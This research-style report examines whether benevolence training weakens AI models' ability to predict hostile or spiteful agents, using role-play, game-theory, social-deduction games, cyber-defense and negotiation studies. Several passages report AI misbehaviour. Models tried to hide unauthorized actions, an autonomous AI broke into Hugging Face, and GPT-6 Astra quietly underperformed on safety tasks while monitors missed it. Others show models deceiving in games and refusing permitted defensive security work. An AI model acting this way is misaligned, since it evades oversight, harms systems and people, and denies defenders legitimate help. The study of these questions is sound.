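How often each character type appears can't explain the main result, because egoists are slightly more common in the collection than paragons and still score much lower. Rarity could still contribute to models' poor performance on villains, who make up only 2.6 percent of the full collection and may be similarly rare in the fiction that models learn from.

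A better alternative explanation is that manipulators are harder to write. An honest character can say what they think, while a manipulator has to say one thing, want another and keep the two consistent throughout a scene. Fine-tuning unrelated to safety can also make a model's characters cruder, as the secure-code controls in the work on persona-model collapse showed. Language models may also be poor judges of subtle villainy. Scoring the novelists' own dialogue would have shown whether the judges also give lower scores to villains written by people, but Yi and colleagues did not do this.

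Safety training probably contributes to the decline, but this study can't show how much. Even if safety training explains all of it, most of the decline comes from training models to be honest and unselfish. A developer who removed only the wish to hurt people, and left the model able to imagine ordinary greed, might see a much smaller decline.

### Poor acting and poor prediction

A model could do badly on Moral RolePlay and still predict villains well. Role-play requires a convincing voice, whereas the purchasing agent mainly needs to predict whether the supplier will cancel the orders. Claude made Maeve a shouting bully, but if asked, it might have correctly predicted whether she would try to trick her way into the tower. If models predict people by pretending to be them, however, poor role-play would lead to poor predictions.

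The judges' comments suggest that models keep their knowledge of how villains behave. One judge objected that open rage didn't suit Maeve and that Erawan was too paranoid to reveal family secrets. The judges are language models too, and presumably had safety training. If their verdicts are right, as they must be for the scores to mean much, a safety-trained model can tell how a manipulative villain ought to behave. This is only weak evidence, though, because spotting a mistake is easier than avoiding one.

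Forecasting would be a much better test. An evaluator could stop a story just before the villain acts, ask the model what happens next, and compare its answer with the story. The stories would have to be new, since a model may remember how a famous novel ends. The model could write its own forecast or choose from a list of possible actions. A list makes scoring easier, but it also shows the right answer to a model that might never have thought of it. Yi and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models choose a character's decision from a list, but those tests have no standard scale of morality.

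If safety training specifically damages a model's ability to predict villains, its predictions should worsen more for villains than for paragons after training. A similar decline for both would suggest that the model had become worse at fiction in general.

### What preference training leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what happens inside a model when training suppresses toxic language. They studied GPT2-medium, a small early language model, and identified 128 vectors among its parameters that are closely associated with toxicity. When the text activates one of these vectors, toxic words become more likely. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

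The training left the toxic vectors essentially unchanged. Tiny adjustments across many layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the vectors less. For example, the original model's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was an obscenity. After training, it was "work", but the obscenity was still third. Lee and colleagues could also easily reactivate the vectors and make the model toxic again.

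GPT2-medium is tiny by current standards, and swearing is very different from planning revenge. But newer experiments on larger models suggest the same thing. Gemma-3-27B could still play a sadist, and the models that Orgad and colleagues altered could still recognize harmful requests. Post-training seems to change a model's usual outputs much more than the knowledge stored in it.

Training a model to be good may not change its behavior in every situation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such conduct need not be malevolent, but a model that is kind in conversation might similarly keep some malevolence in other situations. If such a model still predicted villains well, its developer would learn little about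 whether removing malevolence weakens that ability, because some malevolence would remain.

### Predicting people who retaliate

A model can keep all its knowledge of hostile people and still underestimate how common they are. The best evidence on this is a comparison by Shapira and colleagues, which covered 10,050 human decisions and 120 pairs of models with and without alignment training.

The researchers gave each model the history of a game and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", rather than asking it for a forecast. Refusals therefore can't explain why the aligned models did worse. Different instructions didn't help the aligned models much either. In bargaining and negotiation, the models without alignment training predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do, and in 100 of 106 when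 it assigned a selfish role.

The aligned models were worse at predicting how people react to each other. In the first round of the bargaining game, before either player had done anything to resent, the aligned model predicted better in 61 of 93 pairs. From the second round on, the model without alignment training predicted better in 82 of 86. Vengefulness would appear in these later rounds, when a player who has been insulted or cheated can retaliate.

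Shapira and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In theory, training a model to earn high ratings, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model, gives this result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(rating / β)

A smaller β allows the model to stray further from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a 20 percent chance that an insulted bargainer retaliates and an 80 percent chance that the bargainer stays calm. If raters prefer the calm answer by an amount equal to β, the probability of retaliation falls to about 8 percent. If they prefer it by twice that amount, it falls to about 3 percent. Such a drop would be a clear case of expectation loss. The probability never reaches zero, so a model that updated properly could still correct itself after seeing someone retaliate a few times. However, the formula describes the answers that raters score, and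 this example assumes that forecasts about other people shift in the same way.

This is probably the closest research has come to showing that aligned models underestimate hostile people, but it doesn't quite do so, because the main results measure how closely each model's predictions tracked human choices without separating unexpected hostility from unexpected generosity. The aligned models may also be biased toward textbook rationality rather than kindness. In one-shot games, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with game theory's recommendations, compared with 0.28 for the models without alignment training. Game theory recommends betrayal in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model with this bias wouldn't necessarily overestimate people's kindness. It might predict a greedy supplier accurately but not a spiteful one that gives up its own profit to hurt the hospital.

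The advantage of models without alignment training was also greater among larger models. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. All the models had openly available parameters, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

### Lying and catching liars

Party games such as Mafia can separately measure how well a model deceives and how well it detects deception. A few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others have to identify them by talking and voting. A player who lies to win a game isn't malevolent, but the games can still show whether the two skills depend on each other.

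Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed a four-player version called Mini-Mafia. The mafioso kills one of two villagers during the night, while the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote on whom to arrest. The remaining villager has to decide which of the other two is lying. Ten models played 14,000 games in different combinations of roles, and a short formula predicted the results fairly well:

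ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the mafioso's chance of winning, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at conveying the truth, and v is the villager's skill at detection. If v is zero, the villager is guessing and p is 50 percent. If d is one point higher than m, p is 27 percent when v is 1 and 12 percent when v is 2. But if m is higher than d, a higher v makes the villager more likely to be fooled. So v measures how strongly a model responds to persuasive arguments, which is only partly the same as the ability to detect lies.

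These are the results for six of the models, each of which played 500 games in each role against the same selection of opponents:

| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 199 | 357 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 186 | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 178 | 272 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 177 | 418 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 142 | 289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 280 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini deceived about equally well, but Grok's detection accuracy was 85.7 percent and Claude's was 50.6 percent, no better than guessing. Across all ten models, though, those that won more often as mafioso also tended to win more often as villager, with a correlation of about 0.63. Ten models is a small sample, and more capable models may just be better at everything.

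Claude's mistakes look more like misplaced suspicion than the naivety one might expect from a kind model. In one game, the detective said at once that Bob was the mafioso. Claude called this "a very bold claim", asked for an explanation, and eventually voted to arrest the detective.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a longer game with 18 models. Five crewmates try to complete tasks on a spaceship, while two impostors try to kill them without being caught. After 2,054 games, each model had one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems, were much better impostors than the other models but no better as crewmates. So some training appears to improve deception without improving detection. The ratings measure these skills imperfectly, since crewmates can also win by finishing their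 tasks without catching anybody.

If training can raise one skill without the other, a developer might also be able to reduce a model's ability to deceive without reducing its ability to detect deception. Nobody has shown this in either game, because neither study removed anything from a model.

The games also make the poor scores on Moral RolePlay harder to interpret as a lack of ability. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave the models only the rules, with no examples of deceit, and the models playing impostors worked out how to cast suspicion on others. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao and Vats (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o and had GPT-4 Turbo guess the mafia from the transcripts. It guessed less accurately than it did for games between humans, so GPT-4o's lies were apparently harder to spot than people's. Even if safety-trained models play a scheming queen as a bully,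 they can evidently deceive quite well when a game requires it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a simple probe on unrelated examples of honesty and dishonesty, then applied it to the internal activity of Microsoft's Phi-4 as the model processed statements from the game. The probe scored 0.98 at telling impostors' statements from crewmates', on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They found two sparse autoencoder features that also detected deception well, but steering with these features did not make the model lie less. At least some of what a model uses to represent deception may therefore be separate from what makes it deceive. In GPT-4o, by contrast, turning down the toxic persona feature did suppress misconduct.

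## What security work requires a model to know about attackers

AI systems used in computer security already face real adversaries. Defending a network mostly requires knowing how attacks work and what attackers hope to gain. Whether an attacker also enjoys the damage matters less often, so a model with a poor grasp of malice could still do much of this work well.

### Four defensive tasks

| Task | Knowledge of techniques | Knowledge of the attacker's goals | Knowledge of a wish to harm |
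| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modeling | Essential | Needed to rank threats | Matters for targets that are damaging but unprofitable to attack |
| Malware analysis | Essential | Useful, and often visible in the code | Rarely matters |
| Fraud and social-engineering detection | Essential | Essential | Matters for harassment and revenge |
| Incident response | Essential | Helps predict the next step | Rarely matters during containment |

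Threat modeling means working out who might attack a system, what they could do, and which defenses to build first. Cryptographers use a version that leaves out motives. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that researchers studying AES, a widely used encryption standard, usually assume the attacker can have any text encrypted with a secret key and see the result, as often as they like. A cipher that withstands this attacker is equally safe whatever the attacker's motive. But a hospital can't protect everything to that standard, so it has to guess which systems people will want to attack.

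Malware analysts find out what a hostile program does, and they can often infer its goal from how it works. In 2017, the NotPetya malware displayed a ransom demand, but its design made it impossible for victims to recover their data by paying. Analysts could tell from the code that its purpose was destruction without needing to know whether its makers enjoyed that or were following orders.

Fraud detection depends more on understanding the attacker's goals. If someone posing as the hospital's supplier asks for the next payment to go to a new bank account, the purchasing agent should recognize both the trick and the financial motive. But a former employee might send fake messages in a manager's name just to humiliate the manager. A detector that checks only for attempts to get money or passwords would miss this, so detectors must also account for people who do harm without profiting from it.

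Incident response means stopping an intrusion and establishing what the intruder did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. The company closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials before it knew which model was behind the attack. According to OpenAI, the intruder was an AI model looking for answers to a test. A response team that wrongly suspected a thief or a vandal could have taken the same steps.

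### When motive changes the best defense

Suppose the hospital has two computer systems, and its security team can guard only one at a time. The guard stops any attack on that system, and attackers can't see where it is. Stealing patient records (asset A) gains an attacker 8 and costs the hospital 3. Wrecking the surgery schedule (asset B) gains the attacker 2 and costs the hospital 9. An attacker with spite weight α values the two attacks as follows:

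- A: 8 + 3α
- B: 2 + 9α

The attacker prefers B only if α is above 1, meaning they care more about the hospital's loss than about their own gain. Even a fairly spiteful attacker with α = 0.5 would choose the patient records, which are worth 9.5 to them, compared with 6.5 for the schedule.

If the team guards B, the worst that can happen is a loss of 3. The team doesn't need any model of motive to work this out, which is the appeal of worst-case defense. But the worst case may be rare. Let q be the share of attackers with α above 1:

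- average loss when guarding A: 9q
- average loss when guarding B: 3(1 − q)

Guarding A is better when q, the share of attackers who are malicious in this sense, is below 25 percent. At 10 percent, guarding A loses 0.9 per attack on average and guarding B loses 2.7, so preparing for the worst triples the average loss.

Expectation loss is harmful here only if it moves the estimate across the 25 percent threshold. A model that estimates the share of malicious attackers at 1 percent when it is really 20 percent still makes the right choice. If the true share is 40 percent, the same 1 percent estimate doubles the hospital's average loss, from 1.8 to 3.6.

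The team could also move the guard at random. If it guards A a quarter of the time and B the rest, the average loss is 2.25 whichever asset the attacker chooses. No other schedule guarantees a lower average, although a single attack on B while it is unguarded can now cause a loss of 9.

Worst-case defense still requires some knowledge of malice. The team has to realize that somebody could wreck the surgery schedule and that the loss would be 9. A model that considered only profitable crimes might leave the schedule off the list.

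### Attackers who study the defense

Game theorists call models like this security games, and airports have used them to schedule patrols. In the usual version, the attacker has watched long enough to know how often each asset has a guard, but not where the guard is today. This makes the attacker's motive more important.

Suppose a failed attack gains the attacker nothing. A purely greedy attacker then prefers to attack A as long as the team guards it less than 80 percent of the time. The team could guard A 79 percent of the time and leave B mostly unprotected, with an average loss of only 0.63. This works only if the attacker calculates exactly and cares only about gain.

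Real attackers make mistakes, so many security games assume, as inverse planning does, that they are only roughly rational. In one common version, the chance of choosing a target is proportional to exp(value of the target to the attacker). These are the hospital's average losses per attack:

| Time guarding A | Greedy, exact attacker | Greedy, erratic attacker | Spiteful, exact attacker (α = 2) |
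| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 0.63 | 3.71 | 7.11 |
| 55% | 1.35 | 1.62 | 4.95 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Guarding A 55 percent of the time is about the best the team can do against the erratic attacker. Allowing for mistakes also protects the team against the spiteful attacker, but only a little, because that attacker isn't making a mistake. A team that knew it faced the spiteful attacker could guard A 41 percent of the time and lose about 1.77.

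In this example, knowing about spite reduces the team's loss by only about 0.5 compared with the schedule that ignores motive, while wrongly assuming greed can increase it by nearly 5. If a developer suspects that removing malevolence has damaged a model's judgment of motives, a defense that doesn't rely on that judgment is probably safer, even though it will lose more to ordinary thieves.

### When models refuse to help defenders

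*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful.

Refusals were most common for securing system configurations (43.8 percent) and malware analysis (34.3 percent). The rate was 18.9 percent for incident response and zero for log analysis. Requests containing any of 11 terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for other requests.

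The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students claimed authorization (for example, by saying they were on the defending team), compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. They refused 50 percent of requests that contained both an attack term and a claim of authorization, but that figure is very unreliable because the other percentages imply that it comes from only about ten requests.

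To test whether the claims caused refusals, Campbell and colleagues had a model remove them from requests. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. But they describe rewriting requests that the models had refused. If they left the accepted ones alone, the rate could only have gone down, and some of the fall may have occurred because models answered differently on a second try.

The overall refusal rates are probably too high as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method classified 50 percent as refusals, while human raters classified 35 percent that way. All three models date from 2024.

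These refusals look like a loss of willingness. In one published example, Llama refused a student's request but answered it in full after a slight rewording, so it had the knowledge. The refusals also don't show what removing malevolence does, because a model with α = 0 could still write an attack for an authorized tester.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust claims of authorization because attackers often make false ones. If so, the models were too suspicious rather than too naive. Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models took this mistake further and saw bad intent in nearly every dual-use request.

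Too much suspicion is especially harmful when the defender is an AI agent. A student whose question is refused can rephrase it, but an agent that refuses a step may skip it and report that it has finished. The agent's instructions will probably also say that it is authorized, which might make it more likely to refuse.

### Current models and vetted access

Newer models still refuse a lot of defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models. Hugging Face had this problem when it analyzed an intrusion into its own systems. Its analysts first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the blocked model came from a leading US company. The team then switched to GLM-5.2,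 an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

Such a block may come from one of the separate filters that providers run to screen requests, even if the model would have answered. OpenAI and Anthropic now loosen their safeguards for defenders whose identity and work they have checked.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps to separate the effect of the filters from the model's own refusals. It gives the share of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, that each model completed:

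| Model | Access | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Vetted, without the outside filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted, specialized | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted, specialized | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model itself. These requests are far riskier than everyday defense, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

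GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training that improved some skills and reduced refusals. But a lack of skill can't explain most of the gap. With vetted access, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of a difficult exploit development test, so it was very capable at a kind of work it usually refused in the other evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. Developers can apparently restore a lot of willingness without teaching a model much. This would be harder after unlearning, which can damage the security knowledge itself.

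Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The first covers defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, the second covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, and the third covers the most sensitive infrastructure. Every tier prohibits extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. It aims to decide on first-tier applications within two days, which would be too slow for a company that applied during an attack.

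Access programs also do little for systems that encounter adversaries outside security work. The security team at the hospital might qualify for one, but the hospital's purchasing agent would probably run on an ordinary model with the usual safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* reports that the training also made the model more cautious about users' intent. Campbell and colleagues likewise want models to judge intent instead of reacting to dangerous-sounding topics. Judging intent would make adversary modeling more important, because a model has to understand malicious people fairly well to tell them apart from defenders who use the same words.

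Better judgment could reduce both kinds of mistake. OpenAI reports that its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, although this result isn't specific to security. A model can also hold back without openly refusing. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks, that its responses didn't disclose this, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

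### Breaking ciphers without a model of malice

Anthropic trains Claude to have a good character, and this hasn't stopped it from analyzing attacks very well. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review and was under consideration as a US standard.

The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, and it effectively halves the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with Claude wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

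Claude also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of encryption instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. At first, it wouldn't seriously try because it thought progress was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. Its reluctance had nothing to do with ethics, but a tester who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that Claude couldn't do the work.

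These results are strong evidence that character training doesn't have to ruin a model's knowledge of attack techniques. Anthropic didn't compare Claude with a version that lacked the training, so the results don't show whether the training weakened or improved that knowledge.

They show even less about modeling malicious people. Claude had to find out what an attacker could do to HAWK, and the answer is the same whether the attacker is a spy, an extortionist or a bored student. It didn't have to predict which hospital an attacker would target, or whether they would wreck the surgery schedule even if stealing patient records paid better. A model could break ciphers very well and still badly underestimate how many attackers have a spite weight above 1.

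## What negotiation and defense against hostile agents require

A hospital's purchasing agent has to respond to a particular supplier, and the best response usually depends on that supplier's motive, whereas a cipher has to withstand every attacker regardless of motive. A model that misjudges malice can therefore lose more in negotiation than in most security work.

### What a wrong estimate costs

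Suppose a counterpart demands 4 from you and threatens to do you 10 of harm if you refuse. It would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. You will never meet again, and nobody else is watching. If you refuse, a counterpart with spite weight α values carrying out the threat at 10α − 1.

An ordinary agent, with α = 0, won't carry out the threat, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. An agent with α = 0.5 will, because its net gain would be 4. Any α above 0.1 is enough, so even mild spite makes this threat credible.

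You don't know which kind of agent you are facing. If it carries out the threat with probability p, refusing costs you 10p on average and paying costs you 4, so paying is better only if p is above 40 percent.

| True chance | Model's estimate | What the model does | Average loss | Loss with a correct estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% | Refuses | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 60% | Pays | 4 | 1 |

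Underestimating the threat wastes 2 on average and overestimating it wastes 3, both as expectation loss. A model that thinks too well of people would tend to underestimate the threat, while Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models, which saw bad intent almost everywhere, would probably overestimate it.

This calculation assumes that paying ends the matter. But a counterpart with α = 0.5 gains 4 from hurting you whether or not you have paid, so it would take the money and then do the harm. If q is the chance of harm after payment, paying is better only when:

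10p > 4 + 10q, or p − q > 0.4

What matters is how much the payment changes the counterpart's behavior:

| Counterpart | Harm after refusal | Harm after payment | Better reply in a single encounter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants money, nobody watching | No | No | Refuse |
| Wants money, has a reputation for carrying out threats | Yes | No | Pay |
| Vengeful toward anyone who refuses | Yes | No | Pay |
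| Spiteful toward everybody | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

A model that could identify only whether a counterpart was malicious would reply the same way to a vengeful counterpart as to a generally spiteful one, and that reply would be wrong for one of them.

### Refusing extortionists and sadists

Most real negotiations are repeated or public. The hospital will deal with many suppliers, who can find out how it responds to threats. If everyone knows that it never pays, an ordinary extortionist has no reason to threaten it, because the extortionist would gain nothing from the threat and lose 1 by carrying it out. A vengeful supplier who thinks ahead may also decide against making a threat, since it can foresee a refusal and then a damaging fight that it doesn't yet want. The hospital loses very little by this policy as long as others believe it will refuse, although an extortionist who doubts this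 may carry out a threat to test it.

A sadist with α = 0.5 gains 4 from hurting the hospital even if the hospital never pays anyone, and may not bother to make a demand. To deter the sadist, the hospital has to raise the cost of the attack from 1 to more than 5, perhaps with a contract penalty, or reduce the harm from 10 to less than 2, perhaps by keeping a second supplier ready.

Suppose 100 suppliers would threaten a hospital that pays, 95 of them extortionists and five sadists. Paying them all costs 95 × 4 + 5 × 14 = 450. A known policy of refusal costs 50, all from the sadists. A model that classified all 100 as extortionists would predict no loss under that policy, so it would not recommend spending 20 on a backup supplier that would prevent the loss of 50. If it classified them all as sadists, it would predict a loss of 1,000 and might recommend spending hundreds on protection worth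 only 50.

A model can tell the two apart by estimating the spite weight from the supplier's past choices, as inverse planning does, especially from what it did to customers who had already paid.

Macé and colleagues describe two ways that people complicate this. They cite a 2019 review which found that people taking revenge don't seem to be thinking about deterrence, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. A model that assumed every punisher was calculating would mispredict such people. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss. Someone who makes this mistake may fight hard against a proposal that would help both sides. This looks like spite, but a clear explanation of the figures might end it.

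### Extortion over many rounds

An agent can also extort without announcing a threat. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that allow one player to control how the two players' payoffs relate. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, these strategies respond only to the previous round, yet they can enforce a linear relationship between the payoffs whatever the other player does. The extortionate ones enforce this:

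extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (other player's payoff − P)

P is each player's payoff when both defect, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*.

With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, the other player earns the most by always cooperating, about 1.91 per round, while the extortioner gets 3.73. If the other player always defects, both get 1. The player then loses 0.91 per round and the extortioner loses 2.73, so refusing to cooperate could be a good way to force better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* likewise recommends "unbending" strategies, which can lead to fairness and cooperation.

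The extortioner doesn't need any spite, since it earns more than the payoff of 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Because it says nothing hostile, a model that looked for threatening language would miss it, but one that tracked when each player cooperated and what each earned could notice the pattern without any idea of malice.

People give in to extortionate strategies. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

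Language models can defend themselves in repeated games. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered them in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, and they matched or outperformed the best of them. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked, and adapt quickly when an opponent changed strategy. However, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recalls an earlier tournament in which OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even among hostile opponents, with disastrous results. Whether a cooperative model defends itself depends on how its developer trained it.

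### A reputation for kindness

A benevolent agent might misread others in a negotiation. A separate problem is that others might see it as less spiteful and offer it worse deals. This could happen because of its reputation even if it predicted every counterpart perfectly.

To see how, suppose the roles in the threat example are reversed. A supplier is considering cheating you out of 4, and you could do it 10 of harm in return, losing 1 yourself. If the supplier knows that your α is 0.5, it expects you to retaliate, so it doesn't cheat you. It does cheat you if it knows that your α is 0 and that you will never meet again.

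Macé and colleagues describe this kind of spite as a commitment device. It convinces others that an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, so they give in to its demands more readily. An AI system that shares human values and lacks spite might therefore get worse offers from misaligned competitors.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, mainly because it depends on other agents changing their behavior in response to the intervention. Those agents may not know what determines the system's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining. Macé and colleagues also think that reducing spite will matter most when the rest of alignment has failed. In that case, worse deals for the system aren't a loss for the people whose values it doesn't share. Overall, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

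The argument about missing information seems weaker for commercial products. Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and a supplier with access to the same model could rehearse against it thousands of times. The argument about misaligned systems doesn't apply to the hospital, because its agent is supposed to be aligned.

But an agent can be willing to retaliate without being spiteful. The hospital could sign contracts that automatically end its business with any supplier that cheats, and this would deter the supplier as effectively as an α of 0.5 would. Humans may have needed a desire for revenge partly because they couldn't commit to retaliating so reliably.

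### Forecasts and actions in a simulated crisis

An agent may do badly against a hostile opponent because it misread the opponent, or because it read the opponent correctly and responded badly. The final payoff doesn't show which. In the simulated fishery, for example, the other agents could see how much the antisocial agent caught, but the fish stock still collapsed.

Payne recorded the models' forecasts and actions separately. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which was 1,000 on Payne's escalation scale.

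In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also consistently underestimated its opponents' aggression, by an average of 43 points, and one of its private assessments suggests why it misread them. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2, which usually matched its own actions to its announcements, attributed this to "poor self-calibration", although Claude was doing it deliberately. Payne calls GPT-5.2's error projection, and a leaky quarantine would produce the same error in a model that predicts others by simulating them.

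GPT-5.2 also responded badly. Elsewhere it correctly predicted that Claude would escalate sharply whenever that suited Claude, and it wrote that its own awareness wasn't leading to strong corrections. It continued to show restraint and lost all four of its games that had no deadline.

GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when there was a deadline, winning six of eight games, and this time its opponents misread it. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. It had considered the right explanation and given it too little probability. Nobody had removed malevolence from Gemini, so a model can evidently make this mistake without that intervention.

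Eight of the available actions were concessions, from minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. Better forecasts alone would not have been enough, because a model that never concedes would refuse to give up 4 units even if it knew for certain that it would lose 10 by refusing.

These rivals wanted territory or survival rather than each other's suffering, so the forecasts are weak evidence of how well a model would predict a sadist. Kindness also can't fully explain GPT-5.2's underestimates, given how far the model escalated under a deadline.

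### Insulting, begging and stubborn sellers

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested buyers against unpleasant sellers. The buyer had a secret budget, the seller had a secret minimum price, and they haggled over real products. The buyer scored 1 for getting the product at the seller's minimum and 0 for paying its whole budget or failing to reach a deal. It lost a point for offering more than its budget.

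The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 802 products using only this score, with an ordinary seller as its opponent. They then tested it on 128 other products. Some of the test sellers begged for a higher price, some used insults and threats, and some refused almost every offer.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
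| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results against begging sellers to "artificial empathy". This explanation looks doubtful for GPT-5.4, because the model did almost as well against a begging seller as against an ordinary one. Insults reduced its score by about two thirds.

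Most of the failure seems to be in how the model responds. In one example, the untrained buyer had a budget of $56 and opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer immediately offered all $56, treating its limit as a target. The trained buyer opened at $10 for the same product and got it for $30. The seller was ordinary, so the untrained buyer hadn't failed to recognize hostility but had acted mostly to reach a deal.

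The training greatly improved results against insulting sellers without teaching the buyer anything about insults. But Liu and colleagues didn't record what the buyers expected the sellers to do, so the trained buyer may still misread them to some extent. The insulting seller may also have been a tougher bargainer, since even the trained buyer lost a third of its score. The sellers could do nothing to the buyer except refuse to sell, so their threats were much easier to ignore than a threat to cancel a hospital's orders.

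Evidence from a board game also suggests that models often bargain more softly than they need to. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over a map and negotiate in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Language models accepted 67.6 percent of their deals without making a counteroffer, and humans accepted 56.3 percent. Telling the models to negotiate more aggressively raised their win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. A short instruction can't have taught them much about people, so they probably already had the ability to bargain harder. But a model can be agreeable and still win, since Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted nearly 80 percent of its deals immediately and won about as often as humans.

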